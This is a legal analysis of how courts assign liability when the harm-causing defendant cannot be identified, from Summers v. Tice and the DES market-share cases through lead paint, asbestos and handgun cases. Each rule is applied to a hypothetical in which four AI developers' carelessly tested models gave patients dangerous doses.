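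The American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement covers cases in which only one of the wrongdoers caused the harm. Its 2005 draft also covers harm caused by more than one of them, and requires the plaintiff to show that each defendant's wrongful conduct exposed the plaintiff to a risk of physical harm. It would shift the burden only if the plaintiff cannot reasonably be expected to prove who caused the harm. A patient who never asked for the developers' logs would probably not meet that condition.

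The teenagers also argued that the rule should not apply in a state that had replaced joint and several liability with separate shares. The Supreme Court of Connecticut saw no conflict, because the burden of proof determines who counts as a cause of the injury. A state can then apply its own rule on how much the plaintiff may collect from each defendant.

### From two suspects to twenty

With two equally likely suspects, the chance that either one caused the injury is 50 percent, just short of what the ordinary rule requires. With twenty, it is 5 percent, so a plaintiff who collected the whole loss from one of them would be collecting from the wrong company 19 times out of 20. Finding and suing all twenty is also harder. California's highest court itself declined in 1980, in *Sindell*, to apply the hunters' rule to DES, which about 200 companies had made.

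The four developers in the dosing example fall between these cases. All 400 untraced patients could sue all four, and all four were careless. But the chance that a developer's model caused any one untraced injury is 25 percent for A, 37.5 percent for B, 12.5 percent for C and 25 percent for D. C can fairly say that its likelihood is not "relatively high". If C were the only one able to pay, joint and several liability could leave it owing $40 million, although its model probably caused about $5 million of the harm.

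A further difficulty is that one of the developers may never have endangered the victim. Both hunters fired toward Summers, but if a clinic's assistant ran only on B's model, A's carelessness never put that clinic's patients in danger, even if nobody can now prove which model the clinic used. A could argue that it never exposed them to the kind of risk that the Institute's draft requires.

Even with two suspects, the rule can make a company pay for an injury it did not cause. If A and B split a $100,000 loss that B's model caused, A wrongly pays $50,000. But the ordinary rule makes a larger mistake by leaving the patient, who did nothing wrong, with the full $100,000 loss, while B, which was careless and caused the injury, pays nothing. It seems fairer to put the loss on two careless companies, even though one of them happened not to cause the injury. This argument depends on proof that both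 were careless, so it gives no reason to charge a developer that took proper care.

### A clinic product that uses two models

Suppose one of the 400 patients attended a clinic whose assistant sends each query at random to A's model or B's, choosing A's twice as often, and keeps no record of the choice. If B's model gives dangerous doses twice as often as A's, the two models are equally likely to have given the patient's dose. This case is much closer to the hunting case than a claim against all four developers would be, because there are only two suspects and the patient faced a risk from both until the assistant chose between them.

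If both developers were careless, the burden of proof shifts to them. A can clear itself with a server log showing that it received no request from the clinic at the time, which leaves B as the only suspect. This defence is called exculpation. If neither can clear itself, the patient can collect the full $100,000 from either one under joint and several liability. Under several liability, a court that considered them equally to blame would order each to pay $50,000.

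The dosing example assumes that proper testing would have prevented the overdose, but the patient must still show this. Summers did not have to show anything similar, because the hunters' careless act was the shooting itself.

If the software instead divides its queries evenly, B's model produces two of every three dangerous doses. The patient could then argue that B more likely than not caused the injury. But many courts are reluctant to hold a defendant liable on statistics alone, so the patient would be wise to argue alternative liability as well.

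**If only B was careless**, the burden does not shift. Suppose A tested its model thoroughly but still missed the flaw. The patient must prove in the ordinary way that B's model gave the dose, and a 50 percent chance is not enough. The Supreme Court of Connecticut cites a Delaware case in which the rule did not help a person injured in a car accident, who had never claimed that both other drivers were negligent.

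B would therefore do better to prove that A was careful than to blame A, as defendants in this position usually do. The patient may have an answer if the court treats AI models as products. The Restatement's term is "tortious" conduct, which can include selling a defective product, so a defect in A's model might be enough even though A took care.

Even if the software firm should have kept a log, its failure to do so does not make it a third suspect, because the missing log harmed only the patient's lawsuit. To recover for that harm, the patient would have to show that the firm had a duty to keep the log, perhaps under a statute or a contract, and persuade a court to award damages for the lost claim, which not every state allows.

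The log's value is also hard to determine. If both developers were careless and can pay, alternative liability already gives the patient full compensation. If only B was careless, the log had an even chance of identifying B, so it was worth $50,000 on average. But a court would award nothing if it required proof that the patient would probably have won with the log. A legislature could avoid this problem by presuming that a log the firm was required to keep would have identified the careless developer. The firm would then pay the loss unless it could prove otherwise.

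A and B may argue in their defence that the hunters themselves left Summers unable to prove who shot him, whereas here the software firm's missing log created at least part of the uncertainty. That argument would be stronger if developers had no records of their own. Chan, in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers can design the records on which their future liability will depend. If the burden of proof is on them, a developer that deletes its logs loses its best chance of clearing itself.

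### When the defendants acted as a group

A patient doesn't have to prove whose model caused the harm if they can prove concert of action, meaning that the defendants knowingly took part in the same wrongful conduct. For example, two drivers who race on a public road can both be liable when one of them hits a pedestrian. In a Restatement example that the Supreme Court of California quotes, two hunters shoot at an animal across a road in each other's presence. One hits the animal and the other hits a traveller, and both hunters are liable.

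A defendant can therefore be liable for concert of action even if it proves that it did not cause the patient's harm. But the patient needs evidence of an agreement, or at least a common understanding, and similar carelessness is not enough. If A and B each skipped a test of dosing advice to save money, they acted separately. But if they agreed to skip it so that neither would fall behind, each could be liable for overdoses the other caused.

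The most ambitious attempt to treat an industry as a group came in *Hall v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1972), a case about blasting caps, the small detonators that set off dynamite. Judge Jack Weinstein, of the federal trial court in Brooklyn, ruled on two linked lawsuits. In one, thirteen children had been hurt in twelve accidents across ten states between 1955 and 1959. The caps carried no warning, and the explosions had often destroyed the markings that identified the maker. The children sued six manufacturers and their trade association. Their complaint alleged that the manufacturers had kept accident statistics through the association, considered and rejected putting warnings on the caps, and lobbied against laws requiring them. The manufacturers knew of between 86 and 137 such accidents a year.

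Weinstein let the claim go forward without deciding whether anyone was liable. He reasoned that an industry could be jointly liable if its members were jointly aware of the risk and jointly able to reduce it. An explicit agreement would prove joint control of the risk, and parallel behaviour that implied an agreement might prove it too. Where the maker was unknown, it might be enough that the companies had independently followed an industry-wide practice.

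He was also less strict than the Connecticut judges about who must be in court. The children did not have to sue every possible maker, as long as the caps more likely than not came from one of the six. In the dosing example, A's and B's models together account for 62.5 percent of the dangerous doses, so a patient who did not know which developer supplied the clinic could meet that test by suing only those two. In Connecticut, the claim would fail because C and D were not in court.

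Weinstein set two limits that matter for AI. He wrote that what was fair for an industry of five or ten producers might be "manifestly unreasonable" for one with thousands. He also rejected joint liability in the second lawsuit, where three families had identified the makers of their caps, so this theory would add nothing for the 600 traced patients.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but a patient would still have to show that these developers jointly controlled how they tested dosing advice. Several leading developers founded an association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work together on safety. Sharing research through it would not show that they had agreed to leave out a particular test. If courts treated ordinary cooperation as evidence of joint control, lawyers might advise developers to share less about dangers they had found. Weinstein insisted that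 joint liability would not punish an industry for setting up common institutions, but a company might still see the liability as a reason not to join one.

Common enterprise liability joins the businesses behind one product, whereas *Hall* joined competitors. American regulators already use the idea against networks of related companies that defraud consumers. One proposal would adapt it to driverless cars, making the companies that designed, programmed and built a car jointly liable, without proof of fault, for a crash that nobody could explain. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) would treat the physician, the hospital and the AI manufacturer as one enterprise, strictly liable for the patient's injury. Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of MedTech*, proposes a version for medical systems that keep adapting and whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

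These proposals would help a patient who knows which companies contributed to the product but not which of them made the mistake, though not one who cannot tell whether the product contained A's model or B's. The clinic assistant that uses both models is a special case because A and B both supply it and earn money from it. A court could treat A, B, the clinic and the software firm as one enterprise, and the patient would then win even if only B had been careless.

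Under this rule, A might have to pay even though it took care and perhaps had nothing to do with the injury. *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* objects that strict enterprise liability for medical AI stretches tort law beyond its principles. The objection is strong in A's case because the usual reply, that a proven wrongdoer would otherwise escape liability, does not apply to A. A legislature might still choose such a rule as a form of compulsory insurance, but courts would find it harder to justify.

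### European rules on alternative causes

Section 830 of the German Civil Code leads to much the same result as the hunters' case. If several people took part in dangerous conduct and nobody can establish which one caused the damage, each is responsible for all of it. German courts apply this rule only if each person would be liable once causation was proved, so a patient again loses if one of the two developers was careful. The courts have also refused to apply it when someone else is proved liable for the whole injury. A and B might therefore escape liability if the clinic or the software firm was clearly liable.

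The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a nonbinding model code that a group of scholars published in 2005, divides responsibility by probability. If either of two activities would have been enough to cause the damage and nobody knows which one did, each counts as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it caused it.

The table shows what the patient with a $100,000 loss could recover if A's and B's models were equally likely to have given the dose and both developers could pay.

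| Rule | Both careless | Only B careless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | $0 | $0 |
| Alternative liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| German Civil Code | $100,000 | $0 |
| *Principles of European Tort Law* | $100,000, half from each | $50,000 from B |

The proportional rule works better when there are many suspects, since each of twenty equally likely companies would owe only $5,000. But the patient would have to pursue all twenty and would lose the share of any that could not pay.

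It also gives a strange answer when only B was careless. B caused either the whole injury or none of it, so $50,000 is the wrong amount in every individual case, though it is correct on average. If 100 patients had the same claim, B's model would have injured about 50 of them, and B would pay $5 million for about $5 million of harm.

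## Market-share liability in the DES cases

California's highest court divided a loss by probability in 1980, long before the European scholars proposed doing so. It made each manufacturer of the drug DES pay injured women in proportion to its sales. This rule, called market-share liability, is now the best-known American rule for cases with too many suspects for alternative liability. Some states have rejected it, and those that accept it disagree about how it should work.

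### Why the daughters could not name the maker

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic drug that acts like the hormone estrogen. British researchers invented it in 1937 and never patented it. In 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to let companies sell it to prevent miscarriages, and within a few years the agency considered it safe enough that new makers no longer had to apply. An estimated 1.5 million to 3 million women took it while pregnant. Many of their daughters developed adenosis, a growth that can precede cancer, and far fewer developed a fast-spreading cancer of the vagina or cervix. The FDA banned the use of DES in pregnancy in 1971.

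The cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear, and by then few families could find out which company's pills the mother had taken. Chief Judge Wachtler of the New York Court of Appeals listed the reasons in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). All DES was chemically identical, and pharmacists usually filled a prescription from whatever brand they had. About 300 companies had entered and left the market over 24 years. Witnesses had died and pharmacies had lost their records. The makers could seldom help, because they sold to wholesalers and did not know which patients took their pills.

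Judith Sindell had a malignant bladder tumour removed and needed regular examinations for adenosis. She sued eleven drug companies, but the trial court dismissed her claim because she could not say which of them had made the DES her mother took. On appeal, the California Supreme Court introduced market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

The hunters' rule from *Summers v. Tice* did not fit Sindell's case, because her appeal involved only five of roughly 200 possible makers, and the company that had supplied the pills might not be in the case. However, the judges rejected the companies' argument that the rule applies only to defendants who know more than the plaintiff about what happened.

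Sindell could not show that the companies had acted as a group either. The companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but companies in most industries do that. They used the same formula because federal law required it. The judges also declined to follow *Hall*, the blasting caps case, because DES had far more manufacturers and the FDA had largely set the manufacturers' standards.

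### The rule in *Sindell*

The judges voted four to three to let the claim go ahead under a new rule. The plaintiff must still show that DES injured her and that the makers were at fault. She must also sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90 percent of it. If so, suing all of them would leave only a 10 percent chance that the responsible company was not among the defendants.

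The judges set no minimum market share, although a law review article they drew on had suggested 75 to 80 percent. Five years later, in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons*, the California Supreme Court held that 10 percent was too small, so a plaintiff with Squibb as the only manufacturer in her case could not use the rule.

Once enough makers are in court, each must pay a share of the judgment equal to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. One of the companies Sindell sued had already proved this by showing that it made no DES until after she was born. The defendants can also bring in other makers that she did not sue.

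Suppose a company sold one-fifth of all DES, and 100 women each lost $1 million. If every woman could trace her pills, the company would be responsible for about 20 of the women and would pay them in full, about $20 million in total. If no one could trace their pills, the company would pay each of the 100 women one-fifth of her loss, also $20 million in total. The California Supreme Court used this reasoning to conclude that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

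The calculation assumes that DES is fungible, meaning that all makers' products are interchangeable and carry the same risk. Courts have insisted on this condition so strictly that the rule has covered very few products, a result Rostron (2004) criticizes in *Beyond Market Share Liability*.

### How other judges changed the rule

*Sindell* left open who should bear the share of a maker that was not in court. By the time the question came up again, at least 69 DES cases were pending in San Francisco, and a typical complaint named 170 or more companies. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court unanimously chose several liability, so the plaintiff bears the share of any company that is missing or insolvent. The judges objected that under joint and several liability, what a company paid would depend on its wealth instead of its share of the market.

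As a compromise, the plaintiffs proposed scaling up the shares of the companies in the case until they added up to 100 percent. The judges thought this less unjust than joint liability but rejected it too, because each company would still pay for some of the harm that others had caused.

The plaintiffs also asked why a plaintiff would have to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market if each company paid only its own part. The judges replied that the requirement makes it less unfair to shift the burden of proof. This answer isn't very convincing, because a company with 10 percent of the market pays 10 percent of the loss no matter how many others are sued. The requirement therefore does little to protect it from overpaying, and it can leave a plaintiff like Murphy with nothing.

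Under *Brown*, a plaintiff who relies on market shares also cannot sue for fraud, because fraud depends on what a particular company said and knew. If one of the four developers in the dosing example had lied about its testing, a patient who could not show which developer's model gave the dose could not claim damages for the lie.

Washington's highest court adopted a different version in *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984). Under this version, as the New York Court of Appeals later summarised it, defendants that have not cleared themselves are presumed to have equal market shares totalling 100 percent. A defendant can reduce its share by proving that its sales were smaller, and the defendants that cannot prove their own sales then make up the difference. If every defendant proves its sales, the plaintiff loses whatever share belongs to absent makers. The relevant market can be as small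 as one pharmacy or as large as the country.

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted that anyone could prove market shares, so it asked the jury to divide the loss according to how much each company had contributed to the risk that DES would injure the plaintiff. The jury can consider a company's sales and its conduct, such as whether it tested the drug for use in pregnancy or helped persuade the FDA to approve it. A company can avoid liability by showing that its product could not have caused the injury.

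New York's court ruled in *Hymowitz* after these other states had tried their approaches. A 1986 state law had given people whose DES claims had expired one more year to sue, and nearly 500 cases were pending. The judges thought Wisconsin's approach the most refined, but they did not want juries to assess the conduct of scores of companies in hundreds of trials. They instead based each company's liability on its share of the national market. California had tried using smaller markets and found them unworkable, and many of the New York plaintiffs' mothers had taken the drug in other states.

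The New York Court of Appeals justified its rule by saying that each company should pay for the risk it had created for the public at large. It could not say that each would pay for the harm it had done in New York, because a company's share of national sales might be very different from its share in the state. Under the rule, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay even if it can prove that it did not make the pills the plaintiff's mother took. The judges thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability because its pill had a memorable shape. They still limited each company's liability to its own share of the market.

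Judge Mollen disagreed with both choices. He pointed out that no other state using collective liability for DES had barred companies from clearing themselves, and he would have made the rest jointly liable so that the women recovered in full. The majority answered that a small company with a plain-looking pill could then owe every judgment in full, while a large one with a distinctive pill avoided many of them.

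### Courts that refused, and the Dutch alternative

The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa rejected all of these versions in the 1980s. Iowa's judges said any such change should come from the legislature. Missouri's judges worried that the company responsible might still escape liability while the companies in court paid more than they should.

Illinois joined them in *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1990), although its lower courts had been willing to adopt a form of market-share liability. The Illinois Supreme Court thought the rule departed too far from the principle that a plaintiff must prove who caused the injury. It also thought the surviving sales records were so poor that juries would be guessing at the shares, and it expected the work to take up a great deal of the courts' time. Women in these states could recover only if they found a pharmacist or a prescription record that identified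 the maker.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected market-share liability in 1992 for nearly the opposite reason, that it gave DES daughters too little. Article 6:99 of the Dutch Civil Code applies when harm may have come from any of several events for which different people are responsible, and at least one of those events must have caused it. The court held that this article made each careless DES maker liable for the whole loss unless that maker could prove that its product was not the cause. A daughter did not have to sue every possible maker, or even identify them all. Under market-share liability, she would have had to pursue many companies and go without the shares owed by those that had gone bankrupt, and the court preferred to leave that risk with the makers. A maker that paid could seek contribution from the others. The ruling allowed courts to reduce liability if full payment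 would be unacceptable in the circumstances.

The Dutch approach is much closer to the hunters' rule than to *Sindell*, and it extends that rule further than American courts were willing to.

### The dosing example under each rule

In the dosing example, 400 untraced patients have together lost $40 million. Suppose for now that all four models fail equally often per query, as if they were identical pills. Each developer's share of queries is then also its share of the harm. The patients sue A, B and C, which handle 90 percent of the queries. D has closed, and nobody can sue it.

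| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| California and New York | $16 million | $12 million | $8 million | $36 million |
| Washington, if nobody proves its share | $13.3 million | $13.3 million | $13.3 million | $40 million |
| Washington, if all three prove their shares | $16 million | $12 million | $8 million | $36 million |
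| Wisconsin, if the jury measures risk by queries alone | $17.8 million | $13.3 million | $8.9 million | $40 million |
| Netherlands, before contribution | up to $40 million | up to $40 million | up to $40 million | $40 million |

Washington's rule gives the developers a strong reason to produce their records. C begins with a presumed third of the loss and saves $5.3 million by proving that it handled only 20 percent of queries. A and B must then split the remaining 80 percent and owe $16 million each. B responds by proving its 30 percent, which cuts its bill to $12 million and raises A's to $20 million. A now gains by proving its 40 percent, even though that is more than its original third. Once A does so, the patients lose D's $4 million share.

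Suppose C proves that one clinic never used its model, and a patient at that clinic has lost $100,000. New York's rule would still make C pay its $20,000, and the patient would receive $90,000 from the three developers. The other rules would release C, but they differ in what happens to its share.

If a California court kept the original percentages, A would pay $40,000 and B $30,000, and the patient would receive only $70,000. But the court could instead limit the market to the models this clinic might have used. Without C, A handles 40 of the remaining 80 percent and B handles 30, so A would pay $50,000 and B $37,500. The patient would then fail to recover only D's share of $12,500. The wording of *Sindell* supports this reading because it refers to the DES that the plaintiff's mother might have taken. A Washington court would start by splitting the full $100,000 equally between A and B,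 and a Wisconsin jury could divide it between them according to risk.

If companies can clear themselves but the original percentages stay in place, a company can pay for less harm than it caused. Suppose the clinics that used C's model treated only 200 of the 400 untraced patients. C's model caused 20 percent of all the untraced injuries, so it injured 80 people, all of them among those 200. C clears itself in the other 200 cases and pays 20 percent of the loss in the remaining ones, or $4 million for $8 million of harm. Under New York's rule, C would pay the correct $8 million. A state that lets companies clear themselves therefore needs to recalculate the shares for the remaining cases, which means measuring smaller markets, and the California courts found that very hard to do.

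### Paying without proof of causing this injury

Many critics object that market-share liability abandons corrective justice, the idea that tort law requires a wrongdoer to compensate the person it wronged. If D were still in business, it would have to pay $10,000 to each of the 400 patients, although there is only a 10 percent chance that its model injured any particular patient. Justice Richardson raised this objection in his dissent in *Sindell*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had suggested that a company whose pills did not injure one daughter had probably injured another, so the dispute was about "a mere matching of plaintiffs and defendants". Richardson replied that tort law had required that matching for more than a century.

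The majority answered that a defendant's total payments roughly match the harm it caused. D's model would have injured about 40 of the 400 patients and done $4 million of harm, and paying $10,000 to each of the 400 patients also comes to $4 million. D therefore cannot object to the amount it pays, only to the fact that some of the money goes to people it did not injure. It would be hard to sympathize much with that objection, since D was careless and its own victims are among those paid.

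But this answer depends on the totals matching, and they may not if some companies are easier to identify than others. Suppose A keeps perfect records, so all 400 injuries its model caused are among the 600 traced ones, and A has already paid those patients $40 million. B, C and D caused all the untraced injuries. Under New York's rule, A would still owe 40 percent of the untraced loss, or $16 million, so it would pay $56 million in total for $40 million of harm. A could avoid the extra $16 million in a state that let it prove it didn't cause the untraced injuries. A New York court could reach the same result by leaving traced sales out when it calculates market shares, although that would bring back some of the detailed inquiry that the judges wanted to avoid.

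Another defence holds the company liable for exposing the plaintiff to a risk, rather than for causing her injury. In *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, Geistfeld observes that the California judges never properly explained how the hunters' rule could lead to market-share liability. Scholars had offered the explanation that the plaintiff is compensated for being exposed to a wrongful risk, but only if she was later injured. This fits New York's rule fairly well. But if the risk itself is the wrong, it is unclear why a daughter who was exposed and stayed healthy should receive nothing.

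Geistfeld prefers an explanation that keeps the causation requirement. The plaintiff proves that someone in the group of defendants caused the injury, and no member can avoid liability by arguing that another member may have done it, just as neither hunter could. With A, B and C in court, the patient can show a 90 percent chance that one of them is responsible. This explanation gives the substantial-share requirement a clearer purpose than the judges did in *Brown*. It cannot justify holding a company liable once the company has proved it was not involved, so it supports California's rule better than New York's.

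Richardson also thought it strange that plaintiffs who could not identify the maker might do better than those who could. Several liability reduces this advantage but does not remove it. A patient who can prove that D's model gave the dose can claim only against D, which has closed, and so recovers nothing. An untraced patient with the same injury collects $90,000 from A, B and C. Patients might therefore choose not to look hard for evidence. To address this, Florida's highest court required plaintiffs to make a genuine attempt to identify the maker before using market shares, in *Conley v. Boyle Drug Co.* (1990).

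### Sales records and missing makers

The DES makers told the California Supreme Court that no figures existed for calculating market shares. Doctors had prescribed the drug for other conditions too, and it was unclear which years and which area to count. The majority left these problems for trial. They thought rough market shares were no worse than the way juries already divide fault between careless drivers, which also lacks an exact measure.

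Determining market shares in the DES cases took more work than expected. According to the New York Court of Appeals, the parties in California spent years arguing over shares before they settled on the national market and compiled figures for it. Other states could then learn from that work, which is one reason New York adopted a national market.

The comparison with careless drivers also leaves out how errors accumulate. If juries make separate mistakes in separate cases, some defendants pay too much and others too little, and many of the errors cancel out. A mistake in a single national table skews every case in the same direction. If the table gave A 30 percent instead of 40, A would save $10,000 on each of the 400 patients, or $4 million. Washington's approach handles poor records better in one respect, because a company that cannot prove its sales risks a larger bill. That seems fair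 when the company lost the records itself, but less so when it lawfully discarded them decades before anyone sued.

Even with perfect market-share figures, someone has to bear the shares of makers that no longer exist. In the table above, D's absence costs the patients $4 million. If A had closed instead, they would lose $16 million and recover only $24 million. If a handful of companies did make 90 percent of the DES and could still pay, the problem was smaller than the number of makers suggests.

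Either the patients or companies A, B and C must bear the missing company's share of the harm, though neither group caused it. The patients did nothing wrong, while A, B and C were careless, which favours the patients. The California Supreme Court gave more weight to its original promise that no company would pay for harm from another's products. That promise made it acceptable to hold companies liable without proof of causation, so the judges had good reason to keep it. A state that makes the remaining companies cover the missing share needs another justification, such as the Dutch view that careless makers should bear the risk of one another's insolvency.

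Washington's highest court refined its market-share rule in *George v. Parke-Davis* (1987). Defendants had an incentive to blame absent companies because the court would presume that those companies had equal market shares. The court therefore required defendants to prove how much an absent company had sold. If they do, the plaintiff's recovery falls by that company's share. Otherwise, the defendants that cannot prove their own sales must cover it.

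### Whether judges should make this choice

Richardson feared that market-share liability would discourage companies from developing drugs. The FDA had approved DES for use in pregnancy, and he did not think a company could foresee harm that appeared only in the next generation. He wanted the legislature to decide, and mentioned a proposal to compensate victims with money from a tax on manufacturers.

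Eight years later, the California Supreme Court took the danger to the drug supply seriously in *Brown*, where it refused to hold makers of prescription drugs strictly liable for defective designs. It cited the price of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A dose cost 11 cents in 1982 and $11.40 in 1986, including $8 for insurance. The price rose roughly in step with the number of lawsuits. But most courts already required plaintiffs to prove that a drug maker was at fault, so these figures are better evidence about lawsuits against vaccine makers in general than about market-share liability.

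New Jersey's highest court considered the same kind of vaccine in *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989). A family could not identify the maker of the dose they said had injured their child, so they asked the court to divide the loss among the manufacturers. The court refused, partly because collective liability might threaten the supply of vaccines and slow the development of safer ones. Congress had also set up a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries in 1986, so injured children could still get help.

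Neither reason applies well to DES. Nobody needed companies to keep selling it to pregnant women, and the daughters had no comparable scheme. Liability for an old drug might still make companies more cautious about new ones, though that is true of any liability for harm that takes years to appear.

A court that refuses a remedy is also deciding who bears the loss, because it leaves all of it with the daughters. Richardson's preference for legislation is more persuasive where a legislature is likely to act. New York's legislature revived the women's DES claims in 1986, but the new law did not help those who could not name the maker. The judges in *Hymowitz* reasoned that reviving the claims had raised the women's expectations, and that it would be unjust to dismiss nearly all of the claims because the maker could not be named.

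The limits on a state court's power over out-of-state companies may be a firmer constraint on market-share liability. In general, an American court can order a company to pay only if the company has some connection with the state. *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley* (McGuire, 1991) discusses this requirement as one of the limits on market-share liability. New York's rule is the hardest to reconcile with it, because the rule bases liability on national sales and holds companies liable even for pills they can prove they did not make. A small maker that had never sold DES in New York could argue that the state's courts had no authority over it, and if it won, the plaintiff would lose that maker's share of the damages as well.

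## Counting shares for AI models that are not identical

The DES rules assume that a company's sales measure the danger it created, which was reasonable when every company used the same formula. Lior thinks market-share liability would also suit AI because a few very large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms, such as those from gene editing done with AI, may take years to appear. Lior also argues that companies that learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards are all partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market.

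Concentration is the best of these reasons, because about 300 companies sold DES at one time or another, whereas a patient could realistically sue four developers that together handle the whole market. Delay matters less in the dosing example, because an overdose often shows within days and the patients' real difficulty is missing records. Similarity is the weakest reason, because two models can work in much the same way and still fail at very different rates, as A's and D's do. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the rule beyond DES, partly because they require the product to be fungible.

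### What courts mean by fungible

By 2004, Rostron could list only five other products for which American courts had applied market-share liability in reported cases: mineral spirits, a petrol additive, a vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads. Rostron finds that judges have used "fungible" in three senses without distinguishing them. They may mean that buyers can substitute one maker's product for another's, that the products look alike, or that they are equally dangerous.

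When a court divides a loss by sales, the units it counts need only be equally dangerous. Even DES pills came in different strengths, so the danger was equal per milligram rather than per pill.

AI models are often interchangeable in the first two senses. A software firm can replace A's model with B's fairly easily, and an instruction to give 5 mg every eight hours reads the same whichever model wrote it. But the models are not equally dangerous.

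### Lead paint and brake pads

Dominique Skipworth, a small child in Philadelphia, was hospitalized three times with lead poisoning between 1990 and 1991. Her family could not tell whose lead pigment was in the paint at home, so they sued several makers. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled for the companies. According to FindLaw's *Products Liability Report* (1999), the judges refused to divide liability by market share because lead pigments had many chemical formulas and differed in toxicity. A company that sold a less toxic pigment would have paid for more harm than it caused.

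The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more relaxed view in a similar case, *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). Steven Thomas, who had lead poisoning as a small child in Milwaukee, sued the makers of white lead carbonate, the most common lead pigment in house paint. The pigment had three chemical formulas, but his toxicologist said the differences did not affect how much lead the body absorbs. The court accepted this for the purposes of the appeal, held that products can be fungible without being chemically identical, and let Thomas use the state's DES rule.

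The companies also objected that someone could have applied the paint at any time from 1900 until the ban in 1978, so hardly any of them could prove that their pigment was not involved. The court replied that companies should not escape liability merely because they had sold a dangerous product for so long. The companies further objected that paint manufacturers, not pigment makers, decided how much pigment went into the paint. The court answered that mixing the pigment into paint could at most dilute the poison. That answer would not work as well for AI, because a deployer's changes can make a model more or less dangerous.

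Thomas eventually lost: the jury found that he had swallowed white lead carbonate but that it had not injured him, according to the courtroom video service CVN. Wisconsin's legislature barred such claims in 2011, but Hamilton Consulting notes that a federal appeals court refused to apply the ban to older claims. The same court overturned a lead paint verdict in 2021. Foley's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint* explains that *Thomas* covered only claims against companies as makers of the pigment, while the defendants had at various times also made the paint. Some AI developers also sell finished products, so a legislature that adopted a market-share rule for foundation models would need to say whether it covered those products too.

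In *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992), the California Court of Appeal considered products whose risks differed more clearly. Five plaintiffs said they had breathed asbestos dust while inspecting or replacing worn brake pads, after the maker's name had rubbed off. All the pads used one type of asbestos fibre, but it made up from 40 to 60 percent of a pad's weight. The judges thought this range narrow enough to let the plaintiffs try to prove their case. They distinguished an Ohio case about duct tape, in which the asbestos content ranged from 15 to 100 percent.

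Another California judge, Justice Anderson, attacked this reasoning two years later in a separate opinion in *Richie v. Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc.* He argued that *Sindell* allows no variation at all, and that a pad with 60 percent asbestos contains 50 percent more than one with 40 percent. He thought this difference fell within the duct tape's range of 15 to 100 percent. Rostron points out that the 50 percent is a relative difference between pads, while the tape's range refers to its asbestos content. Measured the same way as the pads, the tape varied by 567 percent.

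Suppose two companies each sell half of all brake pads, one with 60 percent asbestos and the other with 40, and the risk is proportional to the asbestos content. The first company causes 60 percent of the harm but pays for 50 percent, its share of sales. A court might tolerate that error. In the dosing example, the most dangerous model fails four times as often as the safest, and D would pay only $4 million for the $10 million of untraced harm that its model caused. Even judges who agreed with *Wheeler* might find that error too large.

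Dividing liability by market share also suits brake pads better than AI models. A mechanic probably breathed dust from most of the major makers' pads, roughly in proportion to their sales, so each company had probably exposed each plaintiff, whereas an overdosed patient received one wrong dose from one model.

### Blood products, petrol and handguns

Hawaii's highest court adopted market-share liability in *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991), a case about the clotting proteins that people with haemophilia need. HIV had contaminated some batches of these products but not others. In the same year, a federal court in Florida applied market-share liability to them in *Ray v. Cutter Laboratories* because the companies had made all their batches by virtually identical methods. A federal court in Idaho disagreed in 1994, holding that the products were not fungible.

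The Florida court's approach is useful for AI because most of a model's answers are also harmless. Two products are equally dangerous if any one batch, or any one answer, is equally likely to be bad. But similar production methods are poor evidence of equal risk when someone can measure the failure rates directly.

In 2001, a federal court in New York considered a different kind of variation, in how much of a chemical called MTBE oil companies had added to their petrol. The MTBE had allegedly leaked into groundwater. It made up from 2 to 15 percent of the petrol, but the court held that market-share liability could apply. Rostron observes that the risk is uniform if one counts gallons of MTBE instead of gallons of petrol. Other judges had refused to reason this way about petrol containing up to 5 percent benzene. Whether a court treats products as fungible can therefore depend on which unit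 it counts. AI models have no single harmful ingredient to count, so a court would have to measure how often they fail.

In the handgun case, *Hamilton v. Beretta*, the companies differed in both their products and their conduct. A teenager shot Stephen Fox with a gun that someone had bought illegally from the trunk of a car, and the police never found it. A jury put the damages at $4 million and made three careless manufacturers pay according to their shares of the market for .25 calibre handguns, which were 0.23, 6.03 and 6.8 percent. Together they owed about $520,000.

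New York's highest court rejected this use of market shares in 2001. It said that guns are not identical and that the companies had marketed them differently, so they had contributed to the illegal market to different extents. The same objection applies to AI developers, which test and release their models in different ways. In the dosing example, all four developers were careless in testing, but nothing suggests that they were equally careless.

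### Rostron's proportional shares

The judges in *Skipworth* and *Hamilton* had good reason to think that plain market shares would be inaccurate. Rostron argues that courts in that position should look for a better measure instead of dismissing the claim. Under what he calls proportional share liability, sales figures are only one kind of evidence of how much of the danger each company created. A court could adjust them using product tests or expert opinion, or ignore them and use the injuries whose source is known. Rostron had worked for a gun control organisation and represented victims in some of the gun cases, so he is partly defending his own side's argument.

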